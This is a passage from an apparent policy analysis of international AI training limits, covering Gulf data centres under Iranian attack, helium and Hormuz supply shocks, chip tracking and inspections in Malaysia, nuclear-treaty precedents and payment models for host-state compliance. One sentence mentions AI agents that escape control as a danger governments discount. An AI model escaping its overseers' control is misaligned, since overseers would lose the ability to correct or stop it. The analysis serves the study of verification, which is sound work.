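The Gulf states' bargaining position should also improve as they build data centres. In 1971 Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied foreign investment in mines and oil fields, called this kind of shift the obsolescing bargain. Before building, an investor can choose among hosts and demand good terms. Once a mine is built, the investor cannot move it, so the host can demand more. This applies only partly to data centres. OpenAI and Oracle could not move the buildings or the power plants out of Abu Dhabi, but most of the value is in the chips, which fit on a cargo plane and soon need replacing anyway. The UAE's bargaining position should therefore improve less than an oil state's did.

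For now, the United States seems to have more leverage than the UAE over measures that require little sacrifice from the UAE, such as turning away Chinese customers or keeping records of who uses the chips. Persuading the UAE to leave a 5-gigawatt campus idle would be harder, because the campus is central to its plan to make its economy less dependent on oil. The UAE can win small concessions, such as its presumption of approval under the American rule of November 2026, but it has shown no ability to change what American companies do in the United States.

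Like other foreign hosts of data centres, the Gulf states would struggle to restrain an American developer. If OpenAI did a forbidden training run in Abu Dhabi with US government approval, the UAE could cut the power, but it would risk its chip supply and its relations with the United States, whose troops help defend it. China would probably regard the Abu Dhabi campus as American computing capacity located abroad. It would have little reason to trust safeguards overseen only by the United States and the UAE, and would want inspectors who are accountable under the agreement.

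### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

The bargain between the United States and the Gulf also rested on the assumption that the Gulf was a safe place to build, which the war that began on 28 February 2026 has weakened. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

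Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target in an April video that included a map of the site. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with more protection. The rest would probably go to several sites around the country, some perhaps underground. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's. The new designs include drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

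Spreading the campus out would do more to protect it than to limit the training it could do. If the remaining 4 gigawatts went to eight sites, each could still power half a million H100s, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Monitors would have to cover nine places instead of one, though they would still need only one government's permission. The underground sites would be the hardest to monitor, because satellites could see less of them and few governments would want foreign inspectors in a mountain that holds military data. The UAE has good reason to take these measures against Iranian missiles, but a government would also take them to hide a training run.

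Concentrating chips at a few declared sites makes them easier to inspect but also easier to attack. War would also disrupt efforts to count chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a broken chip's destruction to be certified before the chip is removed from the count, and inspectors are unlikely to certify anything during an attack. A government that wanted to divert a few thousand chips could claim that they were buried in the rubble.

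Gulf governments had been telling investors that the region was safe, but after three cloud data centres were damaged, companies that want to build there now have to consider air defence as well as the price of electricity. The damage is weak evidence of how a hardened AI campus would fare.

### Qatari helium and the closure of Hormuz

The same war also halted Qatar's output of helium, a raw material used in chipmaking. Chipmakers blow helium over the back of silicon wafers to keep their temperature steady during etching, and use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers. A South Korean semiconductor professor quoted in AP's *Iran war halts Qatar helium output, threatening global tech supply chains* (2026) says nothing can replace helium for cooling wafers under current manufacturing methods.

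Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. All of Qatar's helium came from Ras Laffan, a complex that separates it from natural gas. Qatar's state gas company stopped production there on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Further strikes later that month caused damage that the company expected would take years to repair.

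Ships could not easily export the remaining helium, because it leaves Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had declared closed to hostile shipping. Exporters ship helium as a liquid in insulated containers that keep it cold for 35 to 48 days, after which it warms and escapes. About 200 of these containers, worth around $1 million each, were stuck in the region. Without them, suppliers elsewhere could not quickly make up the shortfall.

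The states that host chipmaking were badly exposed to a loss of supply from Qatar. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium there. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

Yet the chip factories seem to have kept running. A chemistry professor who follows the shortage had not heard of any company shutting a plant, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026). SK Hynix had said earlier that year that there was "almost no chance" of the shortage affecting it. Companies have reason to reassure their customers, but a long stoppage at a large memory maker would be hard to hide.

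Samsung and SK Hynix probably had several months' supply of helium, which helped at first. After that, chipmakers benefited because suppliers ration helium by importance and rank chip factories near the top. Chipmakers can also outbid almost any other buyer, because helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that spot prices had tripled by October, and that a supplier offered one University of Chicago laboratory half of the previous year's amount.

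Qatar's third of the world's helium supply gave it little power over chips because other countries produce far more than chipmakers use. The semiconductor industry uses about 38 million cubic metres a year, a fifth of the world's helium. Without Qatar, the world still produces about 127 million, and the United States alone produces 81 million, more than twice what chipmakers need. The margin is smaller than these figures suggest, because factories need very pure gas and Tom's Hardware describes Qatar's Ras Laffan as one of only two plants that can make it. But chipmakers managed for months without most of Qatar's output, so they evidently found enough pure gas elsewhere or purified lower-grade helium.

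A helium embargo would therefore be a poor way to enforce an AI development agreement. Qatar could afford one, since it could keep selling natural gas and withhold only the helium. But the embargo would first hurt laboratories and other low-priority users, while chip factories kept buying helium. It could stop the factories only if the United States joined, and the United States has quicker ways to stop them.

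The shortage did strengthen the United States. Its helium exports rose by 70%, and by July the chip hosts in East Asia were buying more helium and similar gases from it than from any other country, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Russia, by contrast, imposed temporary export controls in April, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, and China temporarily banned exports on 10 July, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*. If Taiwan or South Korea ever withheld chips from American companies to enforce an agreement, the United States could now withhold helium in return.

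The American position in helium also has limits. The government sold its helium reserve in 2024, and most American production comes from a single facility in Wyoming. In October 2026 the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material following 60 Minutes report*.

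### Who controls the route

Iran makes no advanced chips and sold chipmakers none of the helium they lost, but it could interrupt the trade by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Traffic began to recover after a ceasefire deal in June, with 25 commercial crossings on 18 June (MarineLink, *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire*, 2026). By 10 July it had fallen sharply again (Nurmamat, *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures*, 2026). In late November about 32 ships a day crossed with American help, compared with 138 a day in 2025 (Khaleej Times, *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?*, 2026).

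Closing the strait has not yet got Iran what it wants. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that on 10 November Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met its conditions. This fits Drezner's argument that control of a hub makes coercion tempting but does not make it succeed. Iran's example mainly shows that a state outside an AI development agreement can interrupt supplies to every party at once.

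### Bromine, neon and gas for Taiwan

South Korea put 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment, including helium and bromine, under review because of their links to the Middle East. Chipmakers use bromine in forming circuits. Jacobs reports in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* that South Korea buys 90% of its bromine imports from Israel. Jordan, the United States and China also produce bromine, so South Korea could change suppliers, at some cost and after testing the new material.

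Something similar happened with neon in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut supplies of the gas, which DUV lithography lasers need. South Korea responded by developing domestic production and looking for other sources. Shortages of such materials can be expensive for a few months, but suppliers usually lose their leverage once customers have a reason to look elsewhere. Rare earths from China, which has deliberately restricted them to apply pressure, are a harder case.

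The most serious dependence may be Taiwan's need for power-station fuel. Taiwan makes nearly half of its electricity from gas, almost all of it imported, and Qatar was one of its largest suppliers before the war. Taiwan can store only enough gas for a couple of weeks. TSMC cannot move its factories to another country's grid as a data-centre developer can move its chips. No agreement could sensibly withhold gas as a sanction, because homes and hospitals would lose power too. China could still stop much of the world's production of advanced chips by blockading Taiwan's gas terminals, whatever Taiwan's government had promised the other parties.

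## What host states can show inspectors

A host state can find out who is using electricity within its borders, even if it cannot stop a developer from finding power elsewhere. It also has customs entries, building permits and factory records, and it decides whether inspectors may enter a site. An AI development agreement would need this information, because a limit on training does little if nobody can tell when a developer exceeds it.

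### The three monitoring tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten give monitors three jobs and set a test of success for each. The table adds the host states that would have to act and what they could supply.

| Task | Test of success | Host states that must act | What they can supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep supervised chips from being misused | No supervised site breaks the agreement | States with declared data centres | Site access, power readings, records of the work done |
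| Bring new chips under supervision | Every new chip above the threshold reaches a supervised site | States with chip and packaging plants, transit states, and the state of destination | Factory output, customs entries, a chip register |
| Find hidden capacity | No site above the threshold stays unknown | Any state with suitable buildings and power | Electricity records, building permits, use of its airspace |

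Monitors who can follow every new chip have to search for hidden hardware only once, when a state joins the agreement, but they have to keep searching if chips keep disappearing on the way from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking and supervision to keep working under a low compute threshold, though at greater cost, because monitors can have a supervised site's power cut off as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

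The eight proposals compared differ in what they ask of host states. Seven include inspections of data centres, and seven include a register of where chips are. Only three include inspections of chip factories, and only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade, which is largely work for customs officers. The proposals seem to focus more on where chips end up than on how they are made and traded.

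### Which methods need a host's consent

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods by whose cooperation each needs. They think a government could use five of them without the suspected state's approval: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which the suspected state has to allow. The last two, automatic location tracking and automatic reports of misuse, need specially designed chips, so they depend on the chip makers.

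Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic than Wasil and colleagues about energy monitoring, which they think requires the electricity company's cooperation. They differ mostly because Wasil and colleagues allow for stolen grid data. An intelligence agency might get such data, but an international body could hardly use it openly as evidence. A willing host state could give inspectors the records.

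| Method | Consent needed | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | None | Find most unconcealed sites above about 10 megawatts (10,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Aircraft and drones | The state that controls the airspace | Show the same outward signs in finer detail |
| Electricity records | The electricity company, and in practice its government | List customers with a large, steady load |
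| Ground sensors for vibration and noise | The host, unless someone places them secretly | Help to confirm a suspected site, even underground |
| Inspection | The host state | Count chips at a known address, whatever its size |

The 10-megawatt figure is based on cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American data showing that 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

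The figure is based on one analysis, by Joshua Clymer. His program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small number of sites, and intelligence agencies may do much better with better images.

The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice and photograph it. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Third countries might be more willing than the core parties to accept flights over their data centres, because they have fewer military secrets that the United States or China would want.

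Electricity records help monitors decide where to look, but they rarely prove that a site is a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Suppose a host has 500 customers with a steady load above 10 megawatts, and satellite images rule out nine-tenths of them. Inspectors would then have a manageable 50 sites to visit. If the threshold were 0.1 megawatts, the list would include supermarkets and cold stores, and in a large country it could run to millions.

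### How much hardware researchers have located

Epoch AI has located facilities that house about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but more than 12 million of those have no address in its catalogue. The share it has located is low partly because it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

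Host states could close much of this gap by legally demanding addresses from the owners, most of which are large companies that would comply. Chips that nobody can trace to an owner are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of these would remain after researchers had followed up the easier leads. That number is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster, though one owner is very unlikely to have them all.

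They also cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. On the assumptions used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have some time to find it. However, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

A host's cooperation is most useful when a company is hiding hardware from its own government. If the government is hiding the hardware, perhaps for military or commercial reasons, it also controls the airspace, the building permits and usually the electricity records. Outsiders must then rely on satellites, spies, suppliers' records and people willing to talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest regularly interviewing employees in person and paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does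 by giving them 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Both would work better at large sites, which employ more people.

### Malaysia's missing chip records

Monitors would track a new chip by matching its serial number across the packaging plant's records, the exporter's declaration, the importer's customs entry and the data centre's register. A chip that appears in one record but not the next needs an explanation. Malaysia, one of the busiest hosts of foreign data centres, does not yet have most of these records.

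Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. In June 2025, AI servers were not controlled under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. Malaysia therefore checks chips as they leave without having registered them when they arrived, so it cannot tell how many are missing.

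Export permits also depend on honest declarations. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that were declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). If each server held eight H100s, which is a guess, the servers could have reached the strictest proposed training limit in about seven weeks. Malaysian customs deserves credit for the seizure, but monitors who relied on customs entries alone would have seen only computer parts.

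Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The list of importers he wants from the United States would let Malaysia create its own records and check whether the equipment later leaves. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that he has also asked Nvidia to be open about its buyers. It also says that Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought its own servers and chips into a data centre. A register of data-centre owners could easily miss hardware that tenants bring in.

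The government knows much more about electricity. In October Johari told parliament that 57 data centres needed about 6,230 megawatts and that another 60 would need 11,172 (Malaysiakini's *Kerajaan negeri diingat tak terlalu ghairah luluskan projek pusat data*). The government has these figures because data centres sign supply agreements with the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional (Free Malaysia Today's *Tarif air tak akan naik semata-mata untuk tampung pusat data*, 2025).

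But officials' figures vary with what they count. The two October figures add up to about 17,400 megawatts for 117 data centres. A few weeks later, Johari put the maximum demand of 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The gap may only reflect the difference between expected and maximum demand, but it is enough to run about 6 million H100s. Monitors would need meter readings for each site, because contracts and forecasts do not show how much power a site uses.

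### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

On 12 November 2026 Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for most AI training) they import. The government also wants to know where each site is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), published the same day, more cautiously says Malaysia was considering the law.

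Operators would also have to pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. The charge is meant to stop companies from reserving power years before they need it, but it would also discourage diversion, because a company that imported chips and then sent them abroad would keep paying for the power the chips were supposed to use.

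Comparing chip imports with electricity use would catch only large discrepancies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. Chips have different power ratings (700 watts for Nvidia's H100 and 1,000 for its B200), their actual draw depends on the work, and cooling and other equipment add an amount that varies by site. With the rough figures used for the Gulf, a 50-megawatt site could hold 50,000 H100s or 25,000 newer chips. Removing 1,000 of the H100s, enough to reach the strictest training limit in a month, would cut the site's power use by only 2%, a drop that a week of lighter use could also cause.

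Tom's Hardware concludes that authorities would need to count the chips on site or track each one, and notes that Johari did not say whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections. Malaysian officials already make verification visits to data centres. The trade ministry has stressed that a visit does not clear a company of wrongdoing, which is sensible, since an official who sees full racks of servers cannot tell from that what was in them last month.

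The disclosure duty would also cover only GPUs under American export controls, according to The Straits Times. This is enough to satisfy the US government, but the register would omit Huawei's chips, which an agreement limiting training would also have to count.

Johari says the United States can ask Malaysia to confirm facts about chips. Under an agreement, Malaysia would need to make the same offer to the agreement's monitors. Until the record includes customers' names, even basic questions will go unanswered. For example, industry estimates reported by The Straits Times suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, while the finance ministry claims that Western companies dominate the largest sites. The two are hard to reconcile, and Malaysia does not have the data to determine which is right.

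### Checking declared sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors could start without any new technology, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, since they might reveal only the general area, but they would need much better protection against tampering.

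Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on a register instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* entries, the probability that they find at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1,000 chips are missing, inspectors need to check 29 entries for a 95% chance of detection on a register of 10,000 chips, about 300 on a register of 100,000, and about 3,000 on a register of a million. This is feasible in any country, provided operators cannot move chips between sites during the count and show the same ones twice.

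Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count what the chips are doing, so the same work proposes that the operator record each job. A verifier would rerun some of the jobs to check the records, and the operator would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

On the usual assumptions, an H100 contributes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour to a training run, so reaching a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its operator would have to explain more than 90% of them to rule out a violation in that month. Unexplained hours also add up across months. If 1% went unexplained every month, the total would pass the limit within ten months. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the whole site would need about eight years to reach it, so monitors could nearly ignore the site unless its operator linked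 it to others.

A less intrusive method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, each group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly internally but have an outside link that is fast enough to answer users' questions and too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any customer's code, a considerable advantage for hosts such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, whose data centres depend on foreign customers. The limit would not stop a single group from training something small, and it would be useless at a site that trains permitted models.

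### Agreements that let inspectors in

Inspectors need legal permission as well as a method. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. Separate documents for individual plants specify what records the operator keeps, where inspectors take measurements and how often they come. States can also choose to accept an additional protocol, adopted by the IAEA in 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

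The host keeps some control over inspections. The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a state can reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies more on third countries. Its monitoring network is designed to have 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries, most of which have never had nuclear weapons. A host typically owns and runs its station under a facility agreement with the treaty organisation, and the data go to Vienna, where all signatories can use them. This lets small countries help monitor large ones, which is roughly what the parties to an AI agreement would want from chip and data-centre hosts.

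However, the treaty never entered into force, so the hosts' duties are weak. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that providing data was voluntary. On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, and even then would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. If an AI agreement began with voluntary reporting, hosts could likewise stop sending data when it mattered most.

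A data centre would be harder to open to inspectors than a seismic station. The host government would need a law obliging a private operator to admit foreign officials, and the operator would need contracts that allow this access. The facility agreement would have to settle where cameras point, who keeps the recordings and whether inspectors learn customers' names. The analyst Royce Tan wants a confidential reporting system in Malaysia that identifies the affected sites without exposing commercial information (The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026)).

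Short-notice visits are good for counting chips, because an operator warned 24 hours ahead could not easily remove 10,000 of them. But the operator could stop a training run in seconds, so monitors would need continuous measurements to check how the chips are used. The host would therefore have to accept equipment that stays on site after the inspectors leave.

### When a host's report is false

A host can supply false data because an operator deceived it or because the government is lying. Inspections limited to declared buildings are poor at catching a government that lies. Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in the 1980s, but inspectors saw only the buildings that Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years.

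The IAEA did better in North Korea, because it had physical evidence to compare with the declaration. Its analysis of samples in 1992 indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and the agency could not force it to open them. The following month, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

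For chips, the best independent evidence would come from other hosts. If Taiwanese and Korean records show that 50,000 accelerators went to a country whose register lists 45,000, monitors can tell something is wrong without entering the country. The government could claim that the other 5,000 broke or went elsewhere, so monitors would need to see the scrapped chips or the next country's import records. They could also compare the government's declarations with the country's electricity use, as economists have done to question China's reported growth. These checks would work better for chips made after the agreement starts, because customs entries for earlier chips can be as vague as "computer components".

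Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection. They do not say how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen when monitors catch a state breaking the agreement. North Korea's withdrawal suggests that this second question is at least as hard as finding the chips.

### Third countries as certifiers between rivals

If the United States and China do not believe each other's reports, a country that both trust might vouch for those reports. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) makes a general argument for this role. Even full access to a model may not reveal why it behaves as it does, so governments increasingly rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as they approve medicines without fully understanding how they work. Whoever runs the audits then gains influence. Tran thinks this creates an opening for "technological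 swing states", technically capable countries between the two powers that can mediate and certify when the powers cannot verify each other.

Tran's three cases give this idea only modest support. South Korea obtained temporary American waivers for its companies' chip factories in China. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI governance in 2019, which industry groups have adopted. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to bring economic development into international discussions of AI. All three countries exercised influence, but none certified to one rival that the other was keeping a promise. Tran presents the study as an initial exploration of selected cases and does not claim a complete causal theory.

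The argument from opacity also applies poorly to a training limit. The fact that nobody fully understands a model matters if the certifier has to judge whether the model is safe. To certify compliance with a training limit, the certifier would have to count chips and chip-hours. This is much simpler in principle, but it requires access to American and Chinese data centres, which a good reputation in AI governance does not by itself provide.

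Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia is still asking Washington who buys Nvidia's chips. A country that cannot get records about companies on its own territory cannot certify what happens in Texas or Inner Mongolia unless the agreement gives it a right to the data.

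Neutral states have tried something similar before. The Korean armistice of 1953 barred both sides from adding to their weapons in Korea, and inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to check arrivals at agreed ports. Each side chose two of the four countries. Their inspectors disagreed about violations, the Swedes and Swiss complained of obstruction in the North, and in 1956 the American-led United Nations Command ended inspections in the South. Each side had inspectors it trusted, but the arrangement had no good way to settle disagreements among them.

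Third countries could more plausibly provide a neutral site for verification. Rerunning samples of declared jobs requires a data centre that both powers trust not to leak their models, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Building one would be somewhat easier in a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, with equipment that both American and Chinese engineers had examined. The host would supply the site, the electricity and legal protection for the staff.

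China would probably reject a certifier that depends on American chips, and nearly every plausible candidate does. Mixed teams of American and Chinese inspectors would avoid this objection for data centres in third countries, because neither power would have to rely on the host's account of what the inspectors found.

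## Why host states cooperate, hedge or sell to both sides

Inspectors can use a host's records and visit its data centres only if its government lets them. Malaysia chose to follow the American rule of November 2026 because it wanted to keep buying Nvidia's chips. A government that needed those chips less, or had a richer customer available, might have chosen differently.

### What compliance has to be worth

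Suppose a host can earn *R* by serving customers that the agreement forbids, such as a developer planning a training run above the limit. Monitors catch the host with probability *p*, and it then loses *L*, perhaps because its supply of chips stops. If it complies, the agreement's members give it *S*, in money, chips or some other benefit. A host that cares only about money should comply if

*S* + *pL* > *R*.

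Suppose *R* is $1 billion, *L* is $4 billion and *p* is 0.2. The expected loss from evading is $0.8 billion, so the payment must exceed $0.2 billion. If the other hosts comply, forbidden customers have fewer places to go, so the remaining host can charge more. If this doubles *R* to $2 billion, the payment must exceed $1.2 billion, six times the earlier threshold.

This makes full compliance expensive. With twenty such hosts, keeping them all compliant would cost the members more than $24 billion, though they might expect to spend about $4 billion. Any host can earn $2 billion by evading once the other nineteen comply, so the members would have to pay each one as if it were the only evader.

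Larger penalties or better inspections could achieve the same result for less money. If the members paid each host only slightly more than $0.2 billion, a penalty of $9 billion would be enough to keep the last host cooperating, and the members would not have to impose it if it deterred the host. If better monitoring raised *p* to 0.5, the expected loss would be $2 billion even with the original penalty, and a token payment would be enough. The chip records that Malaysia lacks would therefore help deter violations even if they never led to a prosecution.

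The inequality is too optimistic because it assumes that a host that cheats gets no payment, but members cannot withhold payment from a cheat they haven't caught. If the host keeps the payment unless monitors catch it, the condition becomes *p*(*S* + *L*) > *R*, and the required payments rise to $1 billion and $6 billion. Members could avoid this increase by paying only after a completed inspection. A host that blocked an inspection to hide something would then go unpaid, even if nobody could prove a violation.

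A penalty also deters a host only if the host expects someone to impose it. If the host sees a 50% chance that the members will overlook a proven violation, the expected loss in the first example falls to $0.4 billion, and the payment must exceed $0.6 billion.

Malaysia gives a rough idea of the real amounts. The bank CIMB's worst case for the American rule implies a little under $1 billion of lost output, close to the first value of *R*. But losing Nvidia's chips would threaten the country's whole data-centre industry, so *L* is probably much more than $4 billion. This would explain why Malaysia complied without being offered anything.

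### Security, companies, sovereignty and fear

Some hosts, such as South Korea, Taiwan and the UAE, depend on the United States for their defence and would not risk that protection for a year's rent from a data centre. For the same reason, they would probably take no action if an American developer broke the agreement with official approval.

The model also treats the host as one decision-maker, although the gains and losses fall on different people. When a Malaysian operator rents chips to a forbidden customer, the operator collects the rent, but every data centre in the country could lose its supply. The government therefore has good reason to police its own operators. In the Netherlands, by contrast, ASML would bear most of the cost of a ban on servicing machines in China, while any gain in safety would be spread across the world. ASML therefore has far more reason to lobby against the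 ban than anyone else has to lobby for it.

Governments also care about who makes the rules, as the Dutch objection to the MATCH Act shows. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, describes a similar attitude in many countries. Few of them expect to become self-sufficient in AI, but they want to be able to make choices in their own interest. A host might therefore accept a smaller payment for following a rule it had helped write.

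Finally, a host may fear the forbidden system itself. Let *D* be the damage that the host expects to suffer because it helped the violator. The condition becomes *S* + *pL* + *D* > *R*. If the violator could easily go elsewhere, *D* is close to zero, because the training run will happen anyway. For the last remaining host, *D* is the full expected damage from the run. So when other hosts cooperate, a host is offered more to help the violator but also expects more damage from doing so.

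In the example with *R* at $2 billion and a payment of $0.2 billion, the last host would refuse the customer if *D* exceeded $1 billion, as it would if the run had more than a 1% chance of doing the host $100 billion of damage. Someone who takes the risk of human extinction seriously would put *D* much higher. But if the compute threshold were very low, most forbidden runs would be harmless, and a host could reasonably put *D* near zero.

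Host governments don't currently seem to give much weight to large shared dangers from AI, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or AI agents that escape control. Stanford FSI found in a memo that debates about dependence on foreign AI rarely touch on these dangers, because many governments regard them as remote. According to the memo, this could change as powerful models spread, particularly if cyberattacks damage essential services. Until then, an agreement would have to rely on payments and penalties.

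### How Pax Silica recruited its members

Pax Silica is the largest current attempt to organise host states with inducements and pressure. The United States launched this coalition on 12 December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, said it "started by focusing on the suppliers", according to Mangalorean's *Pax Silica signals US shift from chips to full AI stack*. Its members therefore include many of the states whose help an AI development agreement would need.

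Sources disagree about how many signatories Pax Silica has. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February. Norway became the fifteenth signatory in May, according to RTTNews' *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten more signed in one week in June, which is consistent with ITIF's count of 25 by August. Other sources counted 24 in September, perhaps because some count the EU, which signed on 25 June, as a member and others count only countries.

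Members get money and access. They can take part in joint investments, and American officials offer them "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that the State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, and describes a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines, about 70 miles north of Manila.

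If divided among 24 members, the fund would provide about $10 million each. All of it would barely cover one host's payment in the cheapest example above. Access to American chips and models is worth far more, but the coalition does not guarantee it. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies seem unable to join the consortia that sell American AI abroad under a separate export programme, which makes that programme less attractive to partners.

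India is a good example of how the United States used membership in Pax Silica itself as an inducement. The United States left India out at the launch, which raised concern in India that a trade dispute was spreading to technology. India signed in February 2026, after the two governments had agreed on the outline of a trade deal (Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*). Helberg had denied any link between trade and membership. The timing makes his denial hard to believe entirely, but he also said that the two sides were talking almost daily, so India might have joined without the trade deal. Bhandari (2026), who studies technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had not expected India to sign so soon.

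### What the members have promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* creates almost no duties. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects, "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology and "intend" to strengthen security cooperation. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. The declaration therefore doesn't require any government to adopt export controls or change the ones it has.

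An earlier draft may have been tougher. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a version in which the signatories sought to build "only" trusted networks, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The copy on a Lithuanian government website has neither phrase. A government that also trades with China can accept the milder wording much more easily, which probably helped the coalition to grow.

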